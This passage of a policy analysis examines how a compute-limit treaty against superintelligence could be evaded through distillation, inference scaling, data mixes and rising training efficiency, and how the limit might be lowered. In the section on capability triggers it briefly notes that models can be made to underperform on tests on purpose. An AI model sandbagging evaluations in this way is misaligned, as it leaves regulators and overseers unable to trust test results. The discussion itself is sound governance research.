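Developers can make a model more capable without much more training compute by distilling a stronger model, enlarging an existing one or using more compute for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training each technique replaces. The table applies their figures to a training run at the limit Scher and colleagues proposed.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Ordinary training that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match |
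|---|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse | 2.5 to about 10 times less training compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Enlarging an existing model | 20 to 76 percent less | 1.25 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| About 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times less | About 10²⁶ FLOP |

The estimate of a tenfold saving from distillation combines quite different measurements. Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but size isn't the same as training compute, and a smaller student may be weaker. In the most direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos report, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

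Studies of reinforcement learning found larger savings. In one, a student model with several expert teachers needed 9.6 times fewer training steps to match a model trained from scratch, and eventually outperformed it by 42 percent. In another, reusing an earlier model cut the compute needed to match that model by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. The smaller saving matters more for a ban meant to keep anyone from going far beyond today's models.

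None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Under a filter, a company could secretly train a large teacher and release only a small student. A ban makes such a teacher illegal but doesn't remove the many strong models that already exist. If people can keep using those models, developers can use them to train students for as long as the treaty lasts.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to regulate "student" models, which are trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the first rule would forbid even a tiny model trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers, and many developers would break it unknowingly because public web pages now contain text written by models above the threshold. The second rule would set the limit for students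 at 10²³ FLOP, which is easier to apply, provided inspectors can see the training data.

The range of savings from enlarging models comes from experiments with small systems. The largest saving was 76 percent, for a model that classifies images. The same method saved 39 and 60 percent on language models such as BERT and early versions of GPT, and other methods saved between 22 and about 50 percent. Nobody has published a comparable test at 10²⁴ FLOP. In one experiment, training the small starting model took 1 percent of the total compute, so a rule that counts compute from every stage would barely reduce the saving.

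Of the ways to improve a model without much more training compute, using more compute to run it has the largest estimated effect. A developer can have the model generate many answers and keep the best, or reason at length before replying. In one experiment, generating ten times as many answers improved results as much as using five times the training compute. In another, on programming problems, generating a thousand times as many answers improved results more than a hundredfold increase in training compute did.

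From studies like these, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which most abilities level off. In mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right, they think that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Where checking is hard, generating a million answers is less useful because someone still has to find the good one.

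The experiments mostly predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes results from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI on abstract puzzles. Performance kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold, so the gains can continue further than the older estimate for general abilities, at least on puzzles with definite answers. The paper also warns that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Without that research, someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it.

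By 2026 nobody had closed this gap in the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says thresholds still miss capability gained through inference, distillation and fine-tuning, and it relies on the figures from Pistillo and Villalobos rather than newer measurements.

Counting inference together with training would barely help. Producing 10,000 tokens with Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A thousand attempts of that length take 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a five-millionth of the compute used to train the model. They would barely count toward the cap in Keep the Future Human, which covers inference as well as training.

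Pistillo and Villalobos would instead convert extra inference into the amount of training compute it replaces. That fits the problem better, but the conversion rate differs by task, and the result depends on how people use a model after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes this dependence on use as a serious obstacle, since a government would have to regulate uses as well as models. It suggests that a second, lower threshold might make the approach workable.

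The cost of extra inference compute gives a treaty only limited protection, because a group that needs one answer may be able to spend a thousand times more on it, even if a company with millions of customers can't do so for every reply. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put ordinary inference at about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Using a million times that much per token for a 10,000-token answer would take 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 18 hours on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

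Heim and Koessler think that enhancements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, but they suggest that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future enhancements. If Scher and colleagues wanted to keep new models below DeepSeek-V3's level even after enhancement, a tenfold margin would put their limit at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

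### Large models with narrow abilities

A compute limit can also catch large models built for one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or steering cars. Hooker's data, which run to 2024, suggest that a high limit would rarely catch them, because notable vision, biology and image-generation models took much less compute than the largest language models. A lower limit would catch more of them. xTrimoPGLM, a model trained on protein sequences, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow a training run of that size, but only with approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

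The draft's exemptions for work that officials consider safe will help with some of these models. A system that takes in camera images and produces only steering commands won't write malware, however much compute was used to train it. But a general model can also do useful scientific work, and its developer would want the same exemption. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one difficulty in checking compliance.

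If a treaty defined narrow models by their training data, developers could adjust the mix to evade its limits. The American executive order of 2023 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, and Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. If a treaty exempted models trained mainly on driving data, a developer could qualify by using 51 percent driving footage and 49 percent general text. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4.9 × 10²⁴ could then go to training on text, nearly five times the general limit.

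A safer exemption for narrow models would depend on what the model can take in and produce, and it would end if anyone trained the model for another purpose. Inspectors would also have to count the compute used to train any general model that the developer started from. Even so, a model that designs proteins might be as narrow as one that drives a car but much more dangerous.

### Small biological models

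According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. They doubt that a compute threshold suits such tools, because data quality matters more than it does for language models, researchers know little about how the tools' abilities grow with scale, and a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many people.

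The American threshold of 10²³ operations was meant to set a separate limit for biology. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, and many other models were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker writes that these models didn't appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. This evidence is from 2024, when the most capable tools were weaker, but it suggests that regulators could learn little about a model's risk from whether it passed the threshold. The threshold could also miss models that can work with biological sequences but weren't trained mainly on them, such as Galactica-120B.

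A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would miss nearly all specialised tools. If they need a hundredth of the compute of a general model, the equivalent limit would be 10²² FLOP. The proposal by Scher and colleagues already requires approval from that level up, so inspectors would see some of these tools but miss smaller ones. A limit low enough to reliably catch the dangerous biological models would also catch thousands of ordinary ones. Because data quality matters so much for biological models, a rule about who may train on the most hazardous biological data would probably reduce the danger more than another compute limit.

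### Other ways to trigger a ban

A treaty could instead use measured capability as the trigger, since its purpose is to prevent dangerous abilities. Tests can identify dangerous models that are small or distilled, include the effect of heavy inference, and show that a large model is harmless. But someone has to build at least part of a model before it can be tested. Heim and Koessler add that developers can choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose, and that outside checks may expose trade secrets.

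Even a well-run test needs interpretation. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could succeed with a model's help. Heim and Koessler are less reassured by a failed test, because testers may not have found the right way to bring out the ability.

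The effect of a capability trigger depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials must show a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that it is safe. With today's tests, requiring proof of danger would probably stop very few models, while requiring proof of safety might stop nearly all of them. A compute limit avoids this dispute because neither side has to show whether a model is dangerous.

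Scher and colleagues would combine their compute limit with a list of approved training techniques, which can catch an unusually efficient method in a training run of any size. But inspectors would have to read the code and judge whether a change is routine engineering or a new method. Heim and Koessler point out that the parts of a training method interact in complicated ways, so this distinction would often be unclear. The list would also block harmless improvements until officials approved them.

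Other proposals from 2026 would limit how companies divide their compute. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making laboratories more transparent. The strictest option in the group's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. A milder option would reserve a minimum share of compute for those customers, for example 70 percent, and another share, such as 25 percent, for safety research that outsiders can inspect.

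If both shares are fractions of total compute, the milder option leaves 5 percent for everything else, including the training of stronger models. A company with a million H100s could train a model on 50,000 of them. At half their full speed, those chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. This 5 percent amounts to more compute whenever the company buys more chips, so a share limit slows a company relative to its size but doesn't keep any particular model from being built.

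The 5 percent cap has an advantage over a training limit because it also restricts experiments. Small trial runs to find better methods count toward the same 5 percent as a large training run, so developers can't escape the cap by splitting their work into pieces. But inspectors have to know what every large group of chips is doing and for whom. A company could sell inference to a friendly customer, who uses it to generate training data and hands the data back. New companies couldn't legally train their first model, because without customers they couldn't meet the 70 percent requirement.

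The Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, proposes a trigger based on automated AI research. Governments would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources to inference, new applications or safety work. One of the drafters' main worries is that AI will speed up its own development. This trigger tracks that more directly than compute does, and it would impose little burden if the speedup never happened.

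AI capability is hard to measure in time to act on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that much of the best information about automated research remains inside companies. By their figures, AI capability in software development doubles every seven months, so a government that took seven months to confirm that a threshold had been crossed would by then be dealing with systems twice as capable. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they recommend preparing to slow it rather than starting now.

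| Trigger | What it catches better than a compute limit | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Small or distilled models with dangerous abilities | Acts only once training has begun; tests are unreliable |
| Approved techniques | More efficient methods at any scale | Needs access to code and constant expert judgement |
| Shares of compute | Research made up of many small runs | Sets no absolute limit; inspectors must classify all use |
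| Automated AI research | AI that speeds up its own development | Depends on company information and thresholds that nobody has set |

These triggers would be easier to combine with a compute limit than to substitute for it. Any training run above the limit would be banned on compute alone, because states won't trust any test at that scale. Inspectors could use capability tests and a list of approved techniques to look for dangerous models trained with less compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues already works roughly this way for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, although it would still miss most specialised biological tools and heavy use of existing models.

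## How better training methods weaken a fixed limit

A fixed limit on training compute becomes more permissive every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would produce a model that would have taken about 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, more than a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about twofold to sixtyfold, and all of them describe years when no ban was in force.

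### Effective compute and the falling limit

Effective compute is a run's training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a base year. If methods are nine times as efficient as in 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because a developer using 2025 methods would have needed that much for the same result. The efficiency gain includes improvements from better data as well as better algorithms.

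To keep the permitted capability constant, states have to keep the effective compute of the largest legal run constant. The limit must then fall as fast as efficiency rises:

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

T₀ is the limit when the treaty starts, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. The limit takes ln 100 / ln g years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP.

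| Yearly gain (g) | Limit after one year (FLOP) | Years until the limit is 10²² | What an unchanged 10²⁴ limit permits after three years, in starting-year FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 4.8 × 10²³ | 6.2 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 10× | 10²³ | 2.0 | 10²⁷ |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²² | 1.7 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.1 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

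The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, then after a little over four years a run that small would match the capability of the smallest runs that the treaty banned on its first day. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, this would take 13 months.

The formula can't hold indefinitely at the higher rates. After ten years at 60×, it gives a limit of about 1.7 million operations, enough to train a 500-parameter model on 550 words. Nobody will fit the abilities of a modern language model into 500 parameters, so progress that fast must slow down well before then.

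### How researchers measured the gain

The figure of 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected scores for how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The paper started from a scaling law and added a factor that makes each parameter and token count for more every year. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two gains multiply. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

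The estimate comes from one of about 90 versions of this model, chosen because it predicted held-out results well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. The estimate covers pre-training only.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability with benchmarks instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before leading models approach full marks, so the paper combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

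To separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The developers had used the same methods at several sizes within each generation, so differences in capability came from compute alone. On average, multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 points. Among models at the frontier, better methods added 0.297 points a year, the same gain as a sixfold increase in compute.

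This result depends on only twelve Llama models. The first two generations imply yearly gains of 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and Ho and colleagues (2025) can't explain the difference. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they looked at models with the best methods for their time rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9×.

The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the four drafters of the 10²⁴ FLOP treaty. He estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with the least compute so far. The median reduction across the scores was 16× a year. An average using weights he chose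 himself was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

The rates from the separate lines range from 2.1× a year at one score to almost 30,000× at another. A critic in the comments blamed the inclusion of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, which many people think used compute inefficiently. Scher removed both models and got an average of 44× and the same median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is therefore the safer figure.

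Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to the compute needed falling about 40-fold a year. But the newer model was trained to reason at length before answering, so some of the gain comes from extra inference compute. Versions of the two models without this training performed similarly.

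His own overall estimate is that the compute needed to catch up falls 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. He predicted that by late September 2026 someone would use about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. The critic predicted about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold fall. Although they disagreed about the method, both expected a fall of far more than 3×.

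In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of both Epoch studies, gives a personal best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists lower figures that seem to agree with one another: the 2024 study's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3× from a study of the price of using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2024 study leaves out post-training, Amodei was guessing, and the price study measures the cost of running models, not training them.

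### Why one rate won't fit every capability

The measured gain depends on which capability researchers choose. In image recognition, a 2020 study found that developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the gain would have looked smaller with an easier target and larger with a harder one. Early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so almost any later method looks like a huge saving. A treaty body that applied a rate measured on one benchmark to the ability to design a pathogen could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

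The 2024 study's estimate also depends on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. According to Ho, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million. The difference between the two models probably arose because xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

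Negotiators would do best to treat 3× a year as a cautious figure for pre-training alone and about 10× as a reasonable planning figure for all training. If they set a schedule at 3× and the true rate was 10×, the largest legal run after three years would be 37 times as powerful as intended (10³ / 3³).

### Whether progress needs large training runs

All of these rates come from a period when developers were also using more compute every year. If better methods come from large experiments, a ban on large runs would itself slow the decline.

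The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models and removed or replaced modern techniques one at a time to see how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, made small-scale training only 7.9 times as efficient. The 2024 study had implied a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly the same period.

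They attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained both types of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to an early form of the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between parameters and data gave another 3.7-fold. Smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

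On this account, much of the seemingly steady progress in methods came from two inventions that became more valuable as developers scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues infer that regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow improvement in methods. They also think a cap would make new methods harder to find, because a method that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. The opposite also happens. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

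However, the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. By contrast, the 2024 study estimated that the transformer's advantage hardly depends on scale, rising from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵, although its method assumed that the transformer lowers loss by a fixed proportion.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP leaves room for large experiments. That limit is about 77 times the scale to which they extrapolated, so researchers could test both of the big changes at a scale where they help. Reasoning models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B also work below the limit. Researchers would mainly miss methods whose advantage appears only above 10²⁴ FLOP, which are of little use to anyone who must stay below it. Aguirre's much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have ruled out almost no research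 when he proposed it.

A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes the broader claim that cheap compute drives discovery. If computing had never become cheaper, it argues, researchers couldn't have afforded the trial and error behind most new methods, and would have been pushed into hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. This seems right about the past, but a ban on large runs wouldn't take away the cheap computing that already exists. A laboratory with 10²⁶ FLOP available in a year could run ten thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP each.

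Better data is another source of gains that may not need large runs. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. He doubts that design changes could explain so much, and thinks most of the improvement came from filtering text and from synthetic data. One early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the compute. Ho also observes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he considers better data the more likely explanation. This observation is probably the most relevant to a treaty because it comes closest to the conditions under a ban, although developers could still run experiments of any size.

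### Research effort and AI assistance

Progress also depends on how much research people do. Ho describes a common model in which each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, where r is the return to research. Under this model, efficiency keeps growing exponentially only if research effort does too.

If r = 1.6 and total research effort had doubled every year before the ban, efficiency would have tripled each year, and half of all the research ever done would have taken place in the final year. If researchers then continued at that year's pace, ten more years would multiply total effort by six and efficiency by about 18. The limit would have to fall to about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁹ if the old trend had continued. Freezing the number of researchers could therefore greatly slow efficiency gains, and a ban that made the field less profitable might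 freeze it without any rule about research.

AI assistance could undo this. In the same example, if AI systems did ten times as much research each year as people had done in the final year, efficiency would rise about 540-fold over the decade, and the limit would have to fall to about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ban on training wouldn't by itself stop a company from using existing models to look for better methods.

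Better methods could also speed up their own improvement, because they allow stronger models within the limit, and those models can do more research. In the simple model, this loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below, and published estimates of r fall on both sides. Ho expects that automating AI research would speed up progress, but he thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosion. He still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to fall to 10¹⁹ in twelve months, which is faster than any review procedure could lower it.

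### Wider access and stronger models

With better training methods, more people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance, and anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect.

In one example, a company with a large compute budget is the first to reach some capability X. As methods improve, a company with a moderate budget reaches X too, but by then the first company has developed something substantially better. Without a treaty, the richest developers therefore tend to encounter new dangers first and may have some time to prepare before others catch up.

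A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would remove most of that lead. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, so hundreds of companies could afford it, and richer companies couldn't legally do a larger one. The performance effect would then improve the best legal model for everyone at once. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that at constant compute, better methods add about 0.3 points a year to their capability scale. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 points, so a fixed limit would permit an improvement of that size about every three and a half years. Their uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year puts that interval between about two and ten years.

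Which effect a treaty limit should control depends on the danger its drafters fear. If they fear that terrorists will get an ability that leading companies already have, they need to control access, and a limit on new training can do little about that when a published model already has the ability. Scher and colleagues mainly fear superintelligence, which no existing model has reached. Their prohibition threshold therefore has to fall in response to the performance effect, before the best legal model becomes dangerous. The access effect matters to them because it would eventually allow training runs that need no approval to produce the same danger.

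Suppose danger begins with a model that would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with the methods of the treaty's first year. Neither threshold changes.

| Yearly gain | Years until a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous | Years until an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 6× | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| 10× | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 16× | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Nobody knows whether 10²⁸ is close to the right figure. But each tenfold error in it changes the times by only about two years at 3× a year and ten months at 16× a year, so the rate matters more than the exact figure.

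The high catch-up rates probably don't apply all the way to a new level of danger. Scher gives reasons why catching up with an earlier model may be faster than progress at the frontier. Developers can train on an existing model's outputs, copy methods that leak or appear in papers, and pursue a result they already know is possible. None of that helps a developer go beyond the best existing model. Ho makes a similar point about distillation, which lowers the compute needed to match a model but doesn't raise the best performance anyone can reach.

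Progress under a ban could therefore come in two stages. If Grok 4 were the best existing model, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 500 times less compute than Grok 4 did, and training methods improving 16× a year would close that gap in 2.2 years. Reaching the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP would take another 20-fold gain. At a slower rate of 3× a year, that would take 2.7 years, for a total of about five years, compared with 3.3 if the 16× rate held throughout. A treaty body that watched developers catch up at 16× or 60× a year might therefore expect them to pass the best existing model sooner than they would. It would still be safer to lower the limit quickly during the first stage, because the second might be just as fast.

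### MIRI's case for restricting research

The draft by Scher and colleagues would curb the yearly gain from better methods by prohibiting research that makes frontier AI more efficient or more capable. They say such a prohibition is normally a bad idea, but they think no ban on superintelligence can work without it. Capability depends on both compute and methods, so a treaty that limits only compute would still let capability grow through better methods.

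If the compute needed to train a dangerous model kept falling 3× a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train one. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring people's own machines and giving up on enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before other controls do.

Sudden jumps worry them more than a steady decline, which at least gives warning. They cite the transformer, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A jump of that size would cut the compute needed to train a forbidden model from 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.4 × 10²⁴, or from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³. The transformer's benefits took years to appear in full, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that those benefits grow with scale. A future method that made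 much better use of fine-tuning or inference might spread faster, since people could apply it to existing models.

Their remaining concern is a different kind of AI that doesn't rely on training large neural networks and might need so little compute that no limit on training would matter.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes, and would look for new methods in the runs that need approval. The drafters cite existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

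To be useful, the restrictions would have to stop most progress in training methods. If states want that progress to weaken a 10²⁴ limit by no more than a factor of ten in a decade, the yearly gain can't exceed 1.26× (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10). On a logarithmic scale, that means preventing about four-fifths of the progress if the trend is 3× a year, and over nine-tenths if it is 20×. Restrictions that only halved a 3× trend on that scale would leave a gain of 1.7× a year, or about 240-fold over the decade.

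### Objections to restricting research

Research on better training methods is easy to hide. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed the drafters assume, those chips could repeat the largest experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, about 10¹⁸ FLOP, in roughly a minute and complete a run of 10²⁰ FLOP in under two hours. Inspectors who look only at chips and large runs would miss this work, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on knowing what people are doing.

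Scher and colleagues can reply that small experiments aren't enough, since many ideas fail at larger scale and the larger runs need approval. That would hold back a company that wants to sell a product, but a government with a secret programme could test promising ideas up to just below 10²² FLOP and keep the results for the day it breaks the treaty. The other parties would then be less prepared, because the restrictions would have led them to stop similar research.

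Deciding which research to forbid is also hard. If Ho is right that most recent gains came from data, the restrictions have to cover selecting and writing better training material. But a hospital that cleans up its records to train a diagnostic model does much the same work as a laboratory that wants a stronger general model. Research into how models work, which could make them safer, can also show developers how to train them more efficiently. A narrow rule would miss much of the progress, while a broad one would place many people with no interest in superintelligence under supervision. Scher and colleagues hope the rule can be "relatively narrow" but concede that it may have to be somewhat broad within AI.

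Even a successful system would give governments, including those that already persecute scientists, reasons to watch researchers, question them and encourage colleagues to report them. The drafters acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse and suggest safeguards such as multilateral control and transparency, but they consider a race to superintelligence a greater threat to freedom. That may be true, but it depends on their view that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. Someone who thinks it is decades away could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

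If a training cap slows research by itself, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, governments might also accept these drawbacks for only a modest extra benefit. The evidence for that effect is too weak to rely on, particularly with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which still allows a lot of experimentation. A cautious treaty could begin by controlling the methods used in training runs that need approval, which inspectors would be checking anyway, and extend the controls to individual researchers only if efficiency kept rising quickly.

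Lowering the limit as training methods improve requires measuring the yearly gain in efficiency, which restrictions would make harder. Today's estimates depend on developers publishing models, benchmark scores and training details. Under a research ban, developers who complied would have few new methods to publish, and those who cheated would keep theirs secret. Whoever sets the limit could then see a gain close to 1× in the public record while a hidden laboratory was still gaining 3× a year. A treaty body could get some independent evidence by letting a small, supervised team search for better methods and report only how much compute they save, but that team would be producing the knowledge the treaty is meant to suppress.

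## Who may lower the limit, and how

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the following years as training became more efficient. He didn't suggest a starting number, a rate of decline or a body to decide on the cuts.

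Drafters can write a schedule of reductions into the treaty, let a technical body revise the limit, tie revisions to tests of newly trained models, or require a formal amendment for every change. The most important difference between these options is what happens when governments disagree. Under a schedule, the limit falls unless governments agree to stop it. Under the other three options, it usually stays the same until someone with authority acts, and an unchanged limit permits stronger models every year.

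### Reductions on a fixed schedule

A treaty could cut the limit to a third each year, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ and then 1.1 × 10²³. Governments would know the future limits when they signed and would not have to persuade each other that training methods had improved.

If the limit is cut once a year and efficiency triples each year, a legal run just before each cut has three times the effective compute the drafters intended. Quarterly cuts of 24 percent compound to the same yearly reduction but keep that multiple below 1.4. They also give developers less reason to rush a large run through in the last weeks before a cut.

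The schedule's weak point is that negotiators would have to choose its rate in advance, and estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. A schedule that is too strict is easier to fix than one that is too lax, because every government with an AI industry has a reason to agree to relax a limit that falls too fast, whereas some government probably benefits from one that falls too slowly and can refuse to speed it up. Negotiators who are unsure should therefore choose a fast rate, although this would forbid some harmless runs until they corrected it.

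### A yearly conference without a voting rule

Miotti also expected the limit to fall, but his draft sets no schedule for lowering it and leaves the matter to the yearly conference in Geneva. The draft has no voting rule for the conference and no amendment clause, so it is unclear whether the conference could change the limit or only discuss it.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that rejected lowering the limit to 10²³ FLOP could therefore go on training at 10²⁴, and its rivals would then have little reason to accept the lower limit themselves.

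States promise only to negotiate about creating the agency that would later take charge of the thresholds, so it might never exist. Until it does, nobody clearly has the authority to impose a reduction. A state that disliked a reduction could also leave the agreement on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Thirty days for the Director-General

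Scher and colleagues have a more developed procedure, though its wording is inconsistent. Under Article III, the Coalition Technical Body "proposes" changes to technical definitions through its Director-General, but Articles IV and XIV allow the body to change the thresholds itself. Any member of the Executive Council can veto these changes, and at first the only members are the United States and China.

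If the technical body can only propose a cut, the cut fails when the council does nothing, because both countries must approve it. If the body can make the cut itself, the cut stands until one of the countries vetoes it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the body as updating the FLOP thresholds as needed, which suggests that the drafters meant it to act unless vetoed.

In an emergency, when waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may change the thresholds immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. To last, an emergency cut therefore needs both countries' approval within that time, while an ordinary cut may need only the absence of an objection. A Director-General who expects the council to delay should therefore consider starting both procedures at the same time.

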